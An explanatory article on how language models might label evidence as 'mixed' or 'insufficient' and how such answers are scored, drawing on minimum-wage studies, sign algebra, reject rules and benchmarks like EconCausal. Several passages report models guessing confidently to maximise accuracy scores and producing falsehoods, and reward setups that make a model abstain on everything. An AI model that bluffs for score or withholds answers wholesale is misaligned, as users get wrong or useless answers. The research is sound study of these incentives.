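# Can Language Models Learn to Answer "Ambiguous" When the Evidence Is Insufficient or Mixed?

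## What an ambiguous label is and how models are tested on it

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. People increasingly ask these programs to judge a body of evidence, such as whether it shows that a policy raises or lowers employment, or whether studies support or refute a claim. An answer that commits to one side is a directional label, such as "increases", "decreases", "supported" or "refuted". When no directional label is right, a test can offer an ambiguous label, meaning any permitted answer that doesn't give a direction. An ambiguous label can be either mixed, meaning that material evidence or effects point both ways, or insufficient evidence, meaning that the available evidence doesn't settle the question either way. Mixed-sign reasoning means finding the overall direction, if there is one, when some parts of the evidence point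 up and others down.

### One question, five evidence records

A model might be asked whether raising the minimum wage lowers employment and have to answer from a record, which is a short text containing some evidence. The right answer then depends on what is in the record.

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1993), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change. Employment in the New Jersey restaurants grew by 13 percent relative to the Pennsylvania ones. If this study is the only evidence, the answer for the effect of a higher minimum wage on employment is "increases".

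California later raised its fast-food minimum wage from $16 to $20. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that after two years employment in the state's limited-service restaurants was about 3.5 percent lower than it would have been without the increase. The correct label for a record with only this finding is "decreases". Both answers describe only the evidence in their records, not the effect of minimum wages in general. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, gathered estimates from 88 studies on that broader topic.

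A third record is based on the economist Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, which compared states that raised their minimum wage after 2013 with states that stayed at the federal floor. By 2023–2025 the gap in restaurant employment had changed by 0.3 percent, with a margin of error of 3.3 points either way. That range includes zero, so the right answer is the null label, which means the study found no statistically significant effect. The null label is not an ambiguous label, because it reports a finding.

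The mixed record comes from *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration* (Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues, 2019), which found that minimum-wage rises significantly reduced employment where many employers compete for workers. The effect was less negative where a few employers dominate, and the estimate was positive in the most concentrated markets. Either label, "increases" or "decreases", would leave out part of this result.

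Insufficient evidence is easy to produce by removing information from a good record. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimates that the California law raised fast-food wages by about 7 percent. A record that includes this estimate but nothing about jobs leaves the law's effect on employment open, however strong the reader's or model's prior is.

### No effect, conflict, gaps and ignorance

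The null label and the insufficient-evidence label are the easiest pair to confuse. A non-significant result means that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect. It doesn't show that there is no effect, although Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers treat it that way. To conclude that an effect is absent or too small to matter, researchers have to set in advance the smallest effect they would care about, then check whether the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lies wholly within that limit. If it does, the study has ruled out a meaningful effect, but if the interval extends past that limit, the study is inconclusive. Oxman, Lavis and colleagues (2009), in *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, illustrate this for policymakers with two hypothetical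 studies with non-significant results, one that nearly rules out an important effect and one that leaves it quite possible.

The conclusion from Dube's comparison of states depends on that limit. The interval runs from a fall of 3.0 percent to a rise of 3.6 percent. Someone who cares only about changes of 5 percent or more can take this as good evidence of no meaningful effect, but for someone who cares about changes of 2 percent it is inconclusive. If the task is to report what the study found, the null label is correct for both readers. If the task is to say whether the question is settled, the second reader should choose "insufficient evidence". The test instructions therefore need to specify the task, or some answers will be marked wrong only because the model interpreted the task differently.

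Missing evidence and conflicting evidence need different fixes. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that a system which picks a direction because it lacks evidence may do better after looking up more. Searching harder doesn't help a system that already had both sides and returned only one. Some conflicts can still be resolved, and Xu allows that better sources, dates or a narrower scope can justify a directional answer. In the study by Azar and colleagues, for example, the effect differs between markets, so a narrower question ("in highly concentrated markets?") gets a directional answer.

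The conflict between the California papers is less clear-cut. Dube ran 32 versions of the analysis and measured the own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each percent by which the policy raises wages. The results range from −0.29 to +0.26. Together with the decline that Clemens and colleagues estimate, they may count as mixed evidence. But estimates on both sides of zero can also be noise around a small effect, and the mixed label applies only when the evidence on each side is material. Careful human labellers could disagree here, which somewhat limits how well any model can score.

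A model's own ignorance is different from insufficient evidence. Suppose a model is asked, with no record attached, what happened to fast-food employment in New Jersey after April 1992. Card and Krueger published an answer, so evidence exists. A model that never learned of their paper should admit that it doesn't know, but it would be wrong to say that the evidence is insufficient. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, separates reasons that lie in the question from those that lie in the model's knowledge and those to do with human values, such as refusing dangerous requests. Like much of the field, it still puts insufficient context and conflicting knowledge together, in the group of reasons that lie in the question. Supplying the record with the question is the simplest way to keep ignorance out of the test, though a model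 may still ignore the record and answer from memory.

### A label on the list, or a refusal to choose

In one test format, the ambiguous label is one of several permitted answers. The prompt lists and defines the answers, the model picks one, and a program compares the pick with the reference answer. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses this format for findings in economics, with the labels plus, minus, None and Mixed. Its main tasks have no label for insufficient evidence. When a test has separate labels for conflicting and missing evidence, its results can show whether a model can tell the two apart.

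The other format treats withholding as abstention, or declining to answer. Sometimes abstention is also a listed option, as in the multiple-choice questions covered by *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), which include an "I don't know / none of the above" choice. More often the model writes freely, and someone has to decide whether an answer like "studies differ, but probably yes" counts as declining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for abstention, uses a second language model to decide, and it was right on 88 percent of a sample that people had labelled by hand. An error rate of about one in eight can hide a small difference between two systems. Free-text abstention is also less informative, since "I can't say" could equally mean that the evidence is mixed, that there is too little of it, or that the model failed to recall it.

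A program can also abstain on a model's behalf by prompting it for a confidence level and withholding any answer that falls below a threshold. This works only as well as the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90 percent confidence are right. Low confidence is a poor substitute for the mixed label, though, because a model can be highly and correctly confident, based on Azar and colleagues, that the effect goes both ways.

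### Scoring

The table below shows invented results for a model that answered 100 questions. Each row groups questions with the same correct answer, and each column counts how often the model gave a particular answer. The table omits the null label to keep it small.

| Right answer | "Increases" | "Decreases" | "Mixed" | "Insufficient evidence" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increases | 46 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
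| Decreases | 3 | 31 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Mixed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Insufficient evidence | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all answers that were right, here 46 + 31 + 0 + 7, or 84 percent. The model scored this well without ever using the mixed label. Only 5 questions in 100 called for that label, so a model that never uses it could still reach 95 percent.

Accuracy per class exposes the problem at once. It is 92 percent for "increases", 89 for "decreases", 70 for "insufficient evidence" and zero for "mixed". It has a blind spot of its own, though, because a model could score 100 percent on "mixed" by giving that answer to everything. The F1 score guards against this by combining two shares. Recall, *R*, is the accuracy per class just described. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's uses of a label that were correct. For each label,

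$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For "increases", precision is 46 out of 54 and F1 is 0.88. F1 is 0.89 for "decreases" and 0.67 for "insufficient evidence", and a label the model never uses gets an F1 of zero. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, here 0.61, so the 5 mixed questions count as much as the 50 "increases" questions.

Two further measures concern whether the model commits to a direction. Directional overcommitment, a term from Xu's paper, means giving a directional label when the reference answer is an ambiguous label that the model could have chosen. The model did this on 7 of the 15 ambiguous questions (4 of the 5 mixed ones and 3 of the 10 with insufficient evidence). It answered the fifth mixed question with "insufficient evidence", which is wrong but is not overcommitment. Over-abstention means declining to answer when the evidence is sufficient,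 which the model did on 3 of the 85 directional questions. Neither number means much alone, because a model that always declined would never overcommit but would over-abstain on every directional question.

Now suppose that training gets the model to recognise 4 of the 5 mixed questions, and it answers "increases" on the fifth. It also now answers "mixed" on 6 directional questions it used to get right, 3 in each direction. Accuracy drops from 84 to 82 percent and over-abstention rises from 3 in 85 to 9 in 85, but macro-F1 rises from 0.61 to 0.74 and overcommitment falls from 7 in 15 to 4 in 15. Whether the model is better depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the person using it. Overall accuracy is misleading if false directions are the main worry.

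Published scores with the same name can be calculated differently. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the "abstention rate" as the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, so higher is better. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) defines it as the share of all questions on which the model abstains, whether or not it should, so higher is not necessarily better. Definitions of abstention recall also vary. If both ambiguous labels count as abstaining, the model in the table abstained on 8 of the 15 questions where it should have, which gives 53 percent by AbstentionBench's measure. The formula that Wen and colleagues list adds wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator, which gives the same model 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy separately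 for questions with and without an answer (91 and 53 percent for the model in the table), but this still combines mixed and insufficient evidence.

### Prompting and training

Prompting changes the model's input but not the model. The prompt can include definitions of each label, rules for when to use it, and worked examples. Xu's prompt lists four conditions for the conflict label and gives three examples of its use. Prompting takes little effort and is the baseline that any training has to outperform.

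Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. A pair might consist of the Azar record and the answer "mixed", and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that answer more probable. What the model can learn depends on which pairs are chosen. One method in the survey by Wen and colleagues replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know". This addresses what the model doesn't know, and there is no particular reason to expect it to teach the model anything about conflicting studies.

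In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's own outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The rule might give one point for the right label, zero for needless withholding and minus one for a false direction. *TIAR* (2026) applies the method to abstention by reweighting the "advantage", a measure of how much better an output scored than a baseline. Preference optimization, a related family of methods, trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If any of these methods rewards withholding too much, the model can learn to answer "insufficient evidence" to everything because it is the safe choice.

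### What a transfer test holds out

Transfer means that behaviour learned on one set of topics, tasks or time offsets also appears on others absent from training. A random split of the questions is a poor test of this, since two findings from the same paper may land on opposite sides. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem when they train a simple word-based classifier by keeping everything from one paper on the same side, but the test still covers only new papers in a familiar field. A test of topic transfer would leave out a whole field, for example by training on labour economics and testing on medicine. A test of task transfer would change the task, perhaps from predicting an effect's direction to judging a claim. It also helps to change how common ambiguous labels are between training and testing, because a model may have learned little more than to output "mixed" about as often as that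 label appeared in its training data.

Time can also be held out, but "time offset" covers three distances, each of which can change the right label. The first is from the cause to the measured effect. In one of their two data sets, Clemens and colleagues put the California decline at 1.5 percent after one year and about 3.5 percent after two, and for other policies the effect might even change sign. The second is from the evidence to the date of the question. Xu uses a data set built from Wikipedia passages before and after an edit, where two passages may seem to conflict only because the facts changed in between. The third is from the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, to the event in question. If that text ends in 2023, it can't cover the effects of a wage law that took effect in April 2024. Without a record of those effects, the model's honest answer is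 "I don't know", even if there is now plenty of evidence.

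## Theory: when a direction cannot be determined and when to withhold one

Writing the reference answers for a test of mixed-sign reasoning requires deciding which sets of influences have an overall direction. Long before language models, artificial intelligence researchers worked out rules for this, for programs that reasoned about causes without exact numbers. These rules cover only what follows from the signs of the influences, not whether a model that is merely unsure should still give a direction. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has an even older answer to that question.

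### The algebra of signs

A qualitative probabilistic network is a diagram in which arrows join variables and each arrow carries a sign instead of a number. Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the definitions. (The paper is from the 1980s. Like several later ones in this line of work, it bears the year in which it went online.) An arrow from A to B has the sign + if A never makes B less likely, whatever else is going on:

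$$\Pr(B \mid A, x) \ge \Pr(B \mid \bar{A}, x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Here $\bar{A}$ means that A is false, and x is any state of the other variables. The sign is − if the inequality is reversed, 0 if the two sides are equal, and ? if the dependence is unknown.

This definition is strict because the condition must hold for every x. If a minimum wage raises employment in some labour markets and lowers it in others, the arrow from wage to employment can be neither + nor −. The sign 0 is just as strict, because it means there is no influence at all. A null label alone doesn't justify 0, so "?" is safer.

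To find the effect along a path, multiply the signs. Suppose that A affects C only through B. Then the probabilities satisfy

$$\Pr(C \mid A) - \Pr(C \mid \bar{A}) = \left[\Pr(B \mid A) - \Pr(B \mid \bar{A})\right] \times \left[\Pr(C \mid B) - \Pr(C \mid \bar{B})\right]$$

The effect of A on C is the product of two differences, so its sign is the product of their signs. Wellman writes this operation as ⊗:

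| ⊗ | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

This table gives a question mark only when at least one input is a question mark. But an unknown link followed by a link of zero gives zero, so some gaps in the evidence don't matter.

When two paths lead from the same cause to the same outcome, their effects add. The operation for this is ⊕:

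| ⊕ | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The sum of a positive and a negative number can have either sign, depending on which is larger in magnitude, so + ⊕ − is "?". This combination produces two of the nine question marks in the table. In the other seven, at least one input was already unknown. Conflicting influences and missing knowledge therefore produce the same symbol, which corresponds to the umbrella label "ambiguous". Choosing between "mixed" and "insufficient evidence" requires checking the inputs to the sum.

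### Should you get a flu shot?

*Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 2013) gives an example with four variables. A flu shot makes flu less likely (−), and flu makes bodily well-being less likely (−), so the effect along this path is − ⊗ − = +. The shot also makes pain more likely (+), and pain makes well-being less likely (−), which gives + ⊗ − = −. Adding the two effects gives + ⊕ − = ?, so the signs don't determine whether the shot makes well-being more or less likely.

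No rule could do better using the same signs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that flu lowers the chance of feeling well by 60 percentage points, pain lowers it by 10, and the two effects add up. If the shot cuts the chance of flu from 20 to 10 percent and raises the chance of pain by 40 points, the flu path adds 6 points to the chance of feeling well and the pain path subtracts 4, for a net gain of 2 points. For someone whose chance of flu falls from 10 to 5 percent, the flu path adds only 3 points and the pain path still subtracts 4, so the shot causes a net loss of 1 point, even though all four arrows have the same signs for both people.

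One effect marked "?" tends to make others "?" as well. For example, if well-being affects whether the person goes to a doctor, the effect of the shot on going to a doctor is also "?", whatever the other variables do.

Even when the evidence doesn't determine a direction, it can rule out some conclusions. Wellman considers a doctor who can test for a disease, treat it, do both or do neither, where both the test and the treatment carry risks. Of the eight possible strategies, the signs rule out five, including testing and then treating the patient whatever the result. They can't determine which of the other three is best: doing nothing, treating without testing, or testing and treating only after a positive result. A good free-text answer can similarly withhold an overall direction while stating which conclusions the evidence excludes.

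### Ambiguity in the world and ambiguity from lost numbers

According to Liu and Wellman, a relationship can be marked "?" for two reasons. It may be truly ambiguous, because the effect changes direction with the circumstances or along the range of the cause. Or it may have a definite direction that was lost when signs replaced the numbers. The flu shot is an example of the second, because when the shot and well-being are both yes-or-no variables, a complete set of probabilities always determines the direction.

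If only the magnitudes are missing, the right label is "insufficient evidence" until someone supplies them, whereas an effect that is positive for some people and negative for others should be labelled "mixed". The flu shot could get either label, because one path helps and the other harms. A labeller who thinks the question is about the separate effects will answer "mixed", while one who thinks it is about their sum will answer "insufficient evidence". Both readings are reasonable, so the question's wording has to make clear which one is meant.

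Much of the later work on these networks tries to get rid of question marks without a full set of numbers. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2013) does this by recording the strength of each influence. An influence is strong if it changes a probability by at least some cut-off, and weak if it changes it by no more than that. In the paper's fictitious medical example, antibiotics cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but also disturb the gut bacteria, which can cause it too. With a cut-off of 0.30, both arrows on the typhoid path are strong, so that path lowers the chance of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Both arrows on the gut path are weak, so that path raises the chance by at most 0.09, and antibiotics can't make diarrhoea more likely overall.

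Knowing which influences are strong and which are weak doesn't always determine the direction of the net effect. Two strong arrows in a row guarantee a change of at least 0.09, while a single weak arrow can produce any change up to 0.30, so the direction is undetermined when the two oppose each other. Still, the experts who build such a network can sort influences into strong and weak without naming a cut-off. Words like "slight" and "large" can therefore sometimes justify a language model's choice of direction when a record contains no figures, and a labeller who looks only at signs would wrongly mark such a record as ambiguous.

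In the extreme case, one influence is so strong that nothing can offset it. Parsons (2013), in *Refining reasoning in qualitative probabilistic networks*, gives an example in which illness makes a hospital stay more likely and exercise makes it less likely, so the combined effect for someone who is ill and exercises is "?" (undetermined). If illness makes a hospital stay certain, exercise can't change the outcome and the conflict disappears. Parsons also lets the builder of a network specify that one influence is negligible compared with another, or close to it in size, and derives further comparisons from these relations.

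Liu and Wellman's method calculates the numerical effect of one variable at a time and stops once the overall sign is definite. They tested it on thousands of random ten-variable networks, keeping only those with a definite direction. The method still had to process about 70 percent of the variables that a full calculation would have processed in sparsely connected networks, and about 85 percent in densely connected ones. A definite direction can therefore exist but remain unknown until most of these variables have been processed. They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

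None of this helps when the direction of the effect depends on the circumstances. For such cases, Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag (2012), in *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs*, propose the situational sign, a question mark annotated with the direction that currently holds. In their example, a training session makes fit people more likely to feel well and unfit people less likely. If the chance that a person is fit is 40 percent, the chance of feeling well is 0.39 with training and 0.51 without, a difference of −0.12, so the situational sign is negative. The sign has to be rechecked whenever there is new information about the person's fitness, and it is positive for someone known to be fit.

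The minimum-wage result of Azar and colleagues follows the same pattern, with market concentration in place of fitness. A model that answers "decreases" because the average effect is negative may have calculated the average correctly, but its answer applies to the average market, not to minimum wages in general.

### A sign that changes with time

Time is one of the circumstances that can reverse an effect. Suppose that a policy costs 4,000 jobs at once and then adds g thousand jobs each year. After t years its net effect, in thousands of jobs, is

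$$-4 + g \cdot t$$

and all anyone knows about g is that it lies between 1 and 2.

| Time | Effect if g = 1 | Effect if g = 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −3 | −2 | Negative |
| Year 3 | −1 | +2 | Undetermined |
| Year 5 | +1 | +6 | Positive |

The effect crosses zero at t = 4/g, which falls somewhere between year 2 and year 4. Whatever the value of g, the effect is negative before year 2 and positive after year 4. A model that answers "insufficient evidence" at year 1 or year 5 because g is uncertain is therefore over-abstaining.

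At year 3 the interval is −1 to +2 regardless of why g is a range, but the correct label depends on the reason. If g has a single value that nobody has measured well, the evidence is insufficient, and a better estimate would determine the direction (the effect is positive if g is above 4/3). But if g is 1 in some regions and 2 in others, the policy has eliminated jobs in some places and created them elsewhere, and the correct label is "mixed".

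The direction is even harder to determine when the question gives no date. Even if g were known to be exactly 1.5, the effect would be −2.5 at year 1 and +3.5 at year 5, so "does the policy create jobs?" would have no single answer.

Simulations of systems over time raise the same problem. *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (Schoenberg and Eberlein, 2020) describes software that draws the causal links in a simulation and marks their polarity, meaning whether cause and effect move in the same or opposite directions. In a model of yeast, the link from yeast concentration to growth is positive early in the run and negative later. Schoenberg and Eberlein write that such links are rare but common enough that the software must handle them.

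Their diagrams also need a rule for arrows that represent several pathways. Over the whole run, the software adds up the score of the strongest positive pathway at each moment, and does the same for the strongest negative pathway. It then divides the difference between the two totals by their sum. If the result is 0.99 or less, the arrow turns grey to show mixed polarity. This threshold is very strict, because an arrow turns grey once the weaker side makes up half a percent of the total. A test of language models also needs a rule for how much evidence on each side counts as material.

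### Chow's rule

If we consider every value of g between 1 and 2 equally likely, the chance of a positive effect at year 3 is two in three. Whether that is enough to answer "positive" depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied programs that recognise patterns and may refuse to classify an item. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal c. If the likeliest label has probability p, then answering costs 1 − p on average. The program should answer when that is less than c, or in other words when

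$$p > 1 - c$$

and refuse otherwise. This is Chow's rule. With a refusal cost of 0.2, for example, the program should answer only above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so a program doesn't need exact probabilities as long as it knows which side of the line it's on.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between wrong answers and withheld ones when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each label. If a language model is overconfident about "increases" but not about "decreases", a single threshold accepts too many wrong "increases" answers.

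Training and testing usually work with rewards instead of costs. Let a correct answer earn +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r. A model that answers with probability p of being right expects

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1$$

It should answer only if this is more than the r it would get for abstaining. Since 2p − 1 > r is the same as 2p > 1 + r, the condition is

$$p > \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

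This is Chow's rule in different units, with c = (1 − r)/2. If abstaining earns nothing (r = 0), the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. The threshold rises to 75 percent when r is 0.5 and to 90 percent when r is 0.8. At r = 1, the model never gains by answering. In the year-3 example, a model with a two-in-three chance of being right should answer "positive" when r is 0 and abstain when r is 0.5, although its evidence is the same. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement-learning experiments, the reward for abstaining does control the trade-off between accuracy and fewer wrong answers.

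### Why accuracy scoring favours a guess

Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability p of being correct therefore has an expected score of p, which is higher than the score for abstaining whenever p is above zero. The gain from guessing is especially large on directional questions. On 100 questions whose reference answers are "increases" or "decreases", a model with no relevant knowledge would get about 50 points by guessing at random and none by abstaining.

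Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under such scoring abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. They argue that this is one reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even after training meant to remove them. Developers choose and tune models by benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still place an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

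*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, has a good example of how much the scoring matters. It compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first four columns are percentages of all questions, and the last is a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

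| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge.

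Penalizing wrong answers is an old remedy, but the 2025 paper proposes stating the penalty in the prompt so that the model can adjust to it. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p, the probability of being right, exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the preprint prints 2, but the formula gives 3). A model that is 70 percent sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80 percent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

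For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, which was to generate two answers and abstain unless they agreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with Grok 4 falling from 0.49 to 0.36. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21. When the prompt stated the penalty, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, without the safeguard, each model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered.

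### Does stating the threshold work?

Smaller models hardly react to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 75 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points. On up to 40 percent of the questions, one model made decisions that no consistent use of the rule could produce, such as abstaining at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one.

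Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Moon also told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct and asked only whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Reviewing other work, Moon also reports that large models respond to a stated threshold but deviate from it, and that reinforcement learning with an abstention option can produce a model that always abstains.

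Instructing a model to answer "ambiguous" when unsure may make it use the label much more often without making it any better at choosing where to use it. To tell whether that choice has improved, a study has to check which questions get the label and whether the choice changes with the stakes.

A program outside the model can instead take the model's confidence, correct it using questions with known answers, and compare the result with t. Raising the threshold can then never lead to more answers. But the correction has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia collection and applied it to another, the outside threshold did worse at 75 percent than the plain "I abstain" line.

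Training can also reward an honest confidence figure directly, with no threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness. It is the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average gap is

$$p(1 - q)^2 + (1 - p)q^2$$

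and this is smallest when q = p. A user can then apply whatever threshold suits the decision at hand.

### Why "mixed" can be the confident answer

All of these rules treat withholding as an option for a model that doesn't know the right answer, and the proof about guessing assumes that an abstention is never correct. That assumption fails for a test in which "ambiguous" can be the correct label. Kalai and colleagues mention one such test, the Bias Benchmark for QA. In one of its questions, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The listed correct answer is that this is unknown, so plain accuracy scoring gives a full point for that answer and none for naming either person.

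Accuracy scoring treats "mixed" like any other label, so a model that maximises accuracy should choose it whenever it is the most probable. But a rare label seldom is. If a model gives "increases" a 45 percent chance, "mixed" 40 and "decreases" 15, its best choice is "increases". If most hard cases look like this, the model may hardly ever choose "mixed".

Rewards change too when an ambiguous label can be correct. Take a scorer who gives 1 point for the right label, 0 for needless withholding and −1 for a false direction. Treat the two ambiguous labels as one for the moment, and let q now be the chance that it is right. Withholding earns q on average, and a direction still earns 2p − 1, so the model should commit only if

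$$p > \frac{1 + q}{2}$$

The model's estimated probability that no direction is correct replaces the fixed reward r. If the model assigns 60 percent to "increases", 30 percent to "ambiguous" and 10 percent to "decreases", the threshold for giving a direction is 65 percent. The model should therefore withhold one, even though "increases" is twice as likely as "ambiguous".

A threshold on a model's confidence in a direction can lead it to withhold one, but doesn't identify the reason for withholding. The probabilities below are invented, for a model that has read three records about a minimum wage and employment.

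| Record | "Increases" | "Decreases" | "Mixed" | "Insufficient evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports wages but nothing on jobs | 2% | 2% | 1% | 95% |
| Finds gains in some markets and losses in others | 2% | 2% | 95% | 1% |
| Has two small studies that disagree | 2% | 2% | 48% | 48% |

If the model could answer only "increases" or "decreases", it would be split 50–50 on every record. Any threshold above 50 percent would make it withhold an answer all three times, and a reader couldn't tell a gap in the research from a well-documented conflict. With all four labels available, the model can require 75 percent confidence in a label before giving it. It then answers "insufficient evidence" for the record without job figures and "mixed" for the one with gains and losses, each with 95 percent confidence.

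Mixed effects also fall outside the common division of uncertainty into two kinds. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes these as epistemic uncertainty, which is what a model doesn't know, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent ambiguity. A model that correctly reads a record of both gains and losses need not have either kind of uncertainty about what the record contains. "Ambiguous" is then a definite answer, just as "?" is the definite result for + ⊕ − in the sign table.

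For the record with two small studies, the model assigns 96 percent probability to no direction being justified, but splits that probability between two ambiguous labels, one for real disagreement and one for noise. Neither label reaches the 75 percent threshold, so the answer becomes "I don't know", which omits the finding that no direction is justified. A single label covering both cases, or a sentence of free text, would keep that information. Kalai and colleagues divide answers into correct, incorrect and abstain, a scheme they call "deliberately simple" and which has no category for such an answer.

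## Benchmarks: predicting the direction of effects in economics and medicine

Published research is a convenient source of reference answers for mixed-sign reasoning, because researchers have already stated whether an effect was positive, negative, mixed or not significant. The EconCausal benchmark gives the model the setting of an economics study without the result, which the model must predict. The MedEvidence benchmark gives the model a set of medical studies, and the model must determine what they show together. EconCausal has no label for insufficient evidence, and MedEvidence has two such labels but none for mixed evidence, so neither benchmark can show whether a model distinguishes conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

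### Predicting the result of an economics study

The October 2026 version of EconCausal contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and list its causal findings, and kept those that appeared at least twice. Three other models then checked the findings against the papers, which removed another 27.3 percent. When three economics professors rated a sample of 206 findings, 97.6 percent of the labels got at least 2 points out of 3, so most of the reference answers are probably sound.

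Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting and one of four labels: plus, minus, None (the null label) or Mixed. In the prediction task, the model is given everything except the label, which it has to predict. One of the findings is about the New Jersey minimum-wage rise that Card and Krueger studied. The related-study task adds a finding from another paper, including its label. For example, the model might be told that higher subsidies raised insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and have to predict their effect on CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange. The false-label task is the same, except that the label on the other paper's finding is wrong and the model isn't told this.

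The table gives the percentage of questions that 19 models answered correctly on average, by reference label.

| Task | Plus | Minus | Mixed | Null | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, economics | 80.26 | 66.18 | 13.68 | 18.09 | 68.96 |
| Prediction, finance | 80.63 | 64.53 | 24.85 | 10.02 | 67.48 |
| Related study | 83.49 | 72.57 | 49.12 | 24.36 | 74.75 |
| False label | 65.93 | 52.79 | 53.22 | 24.19 | 58.66 |
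| Average of the four rows | 77.58 | 64.02 | 35.22 | 19.16 | |

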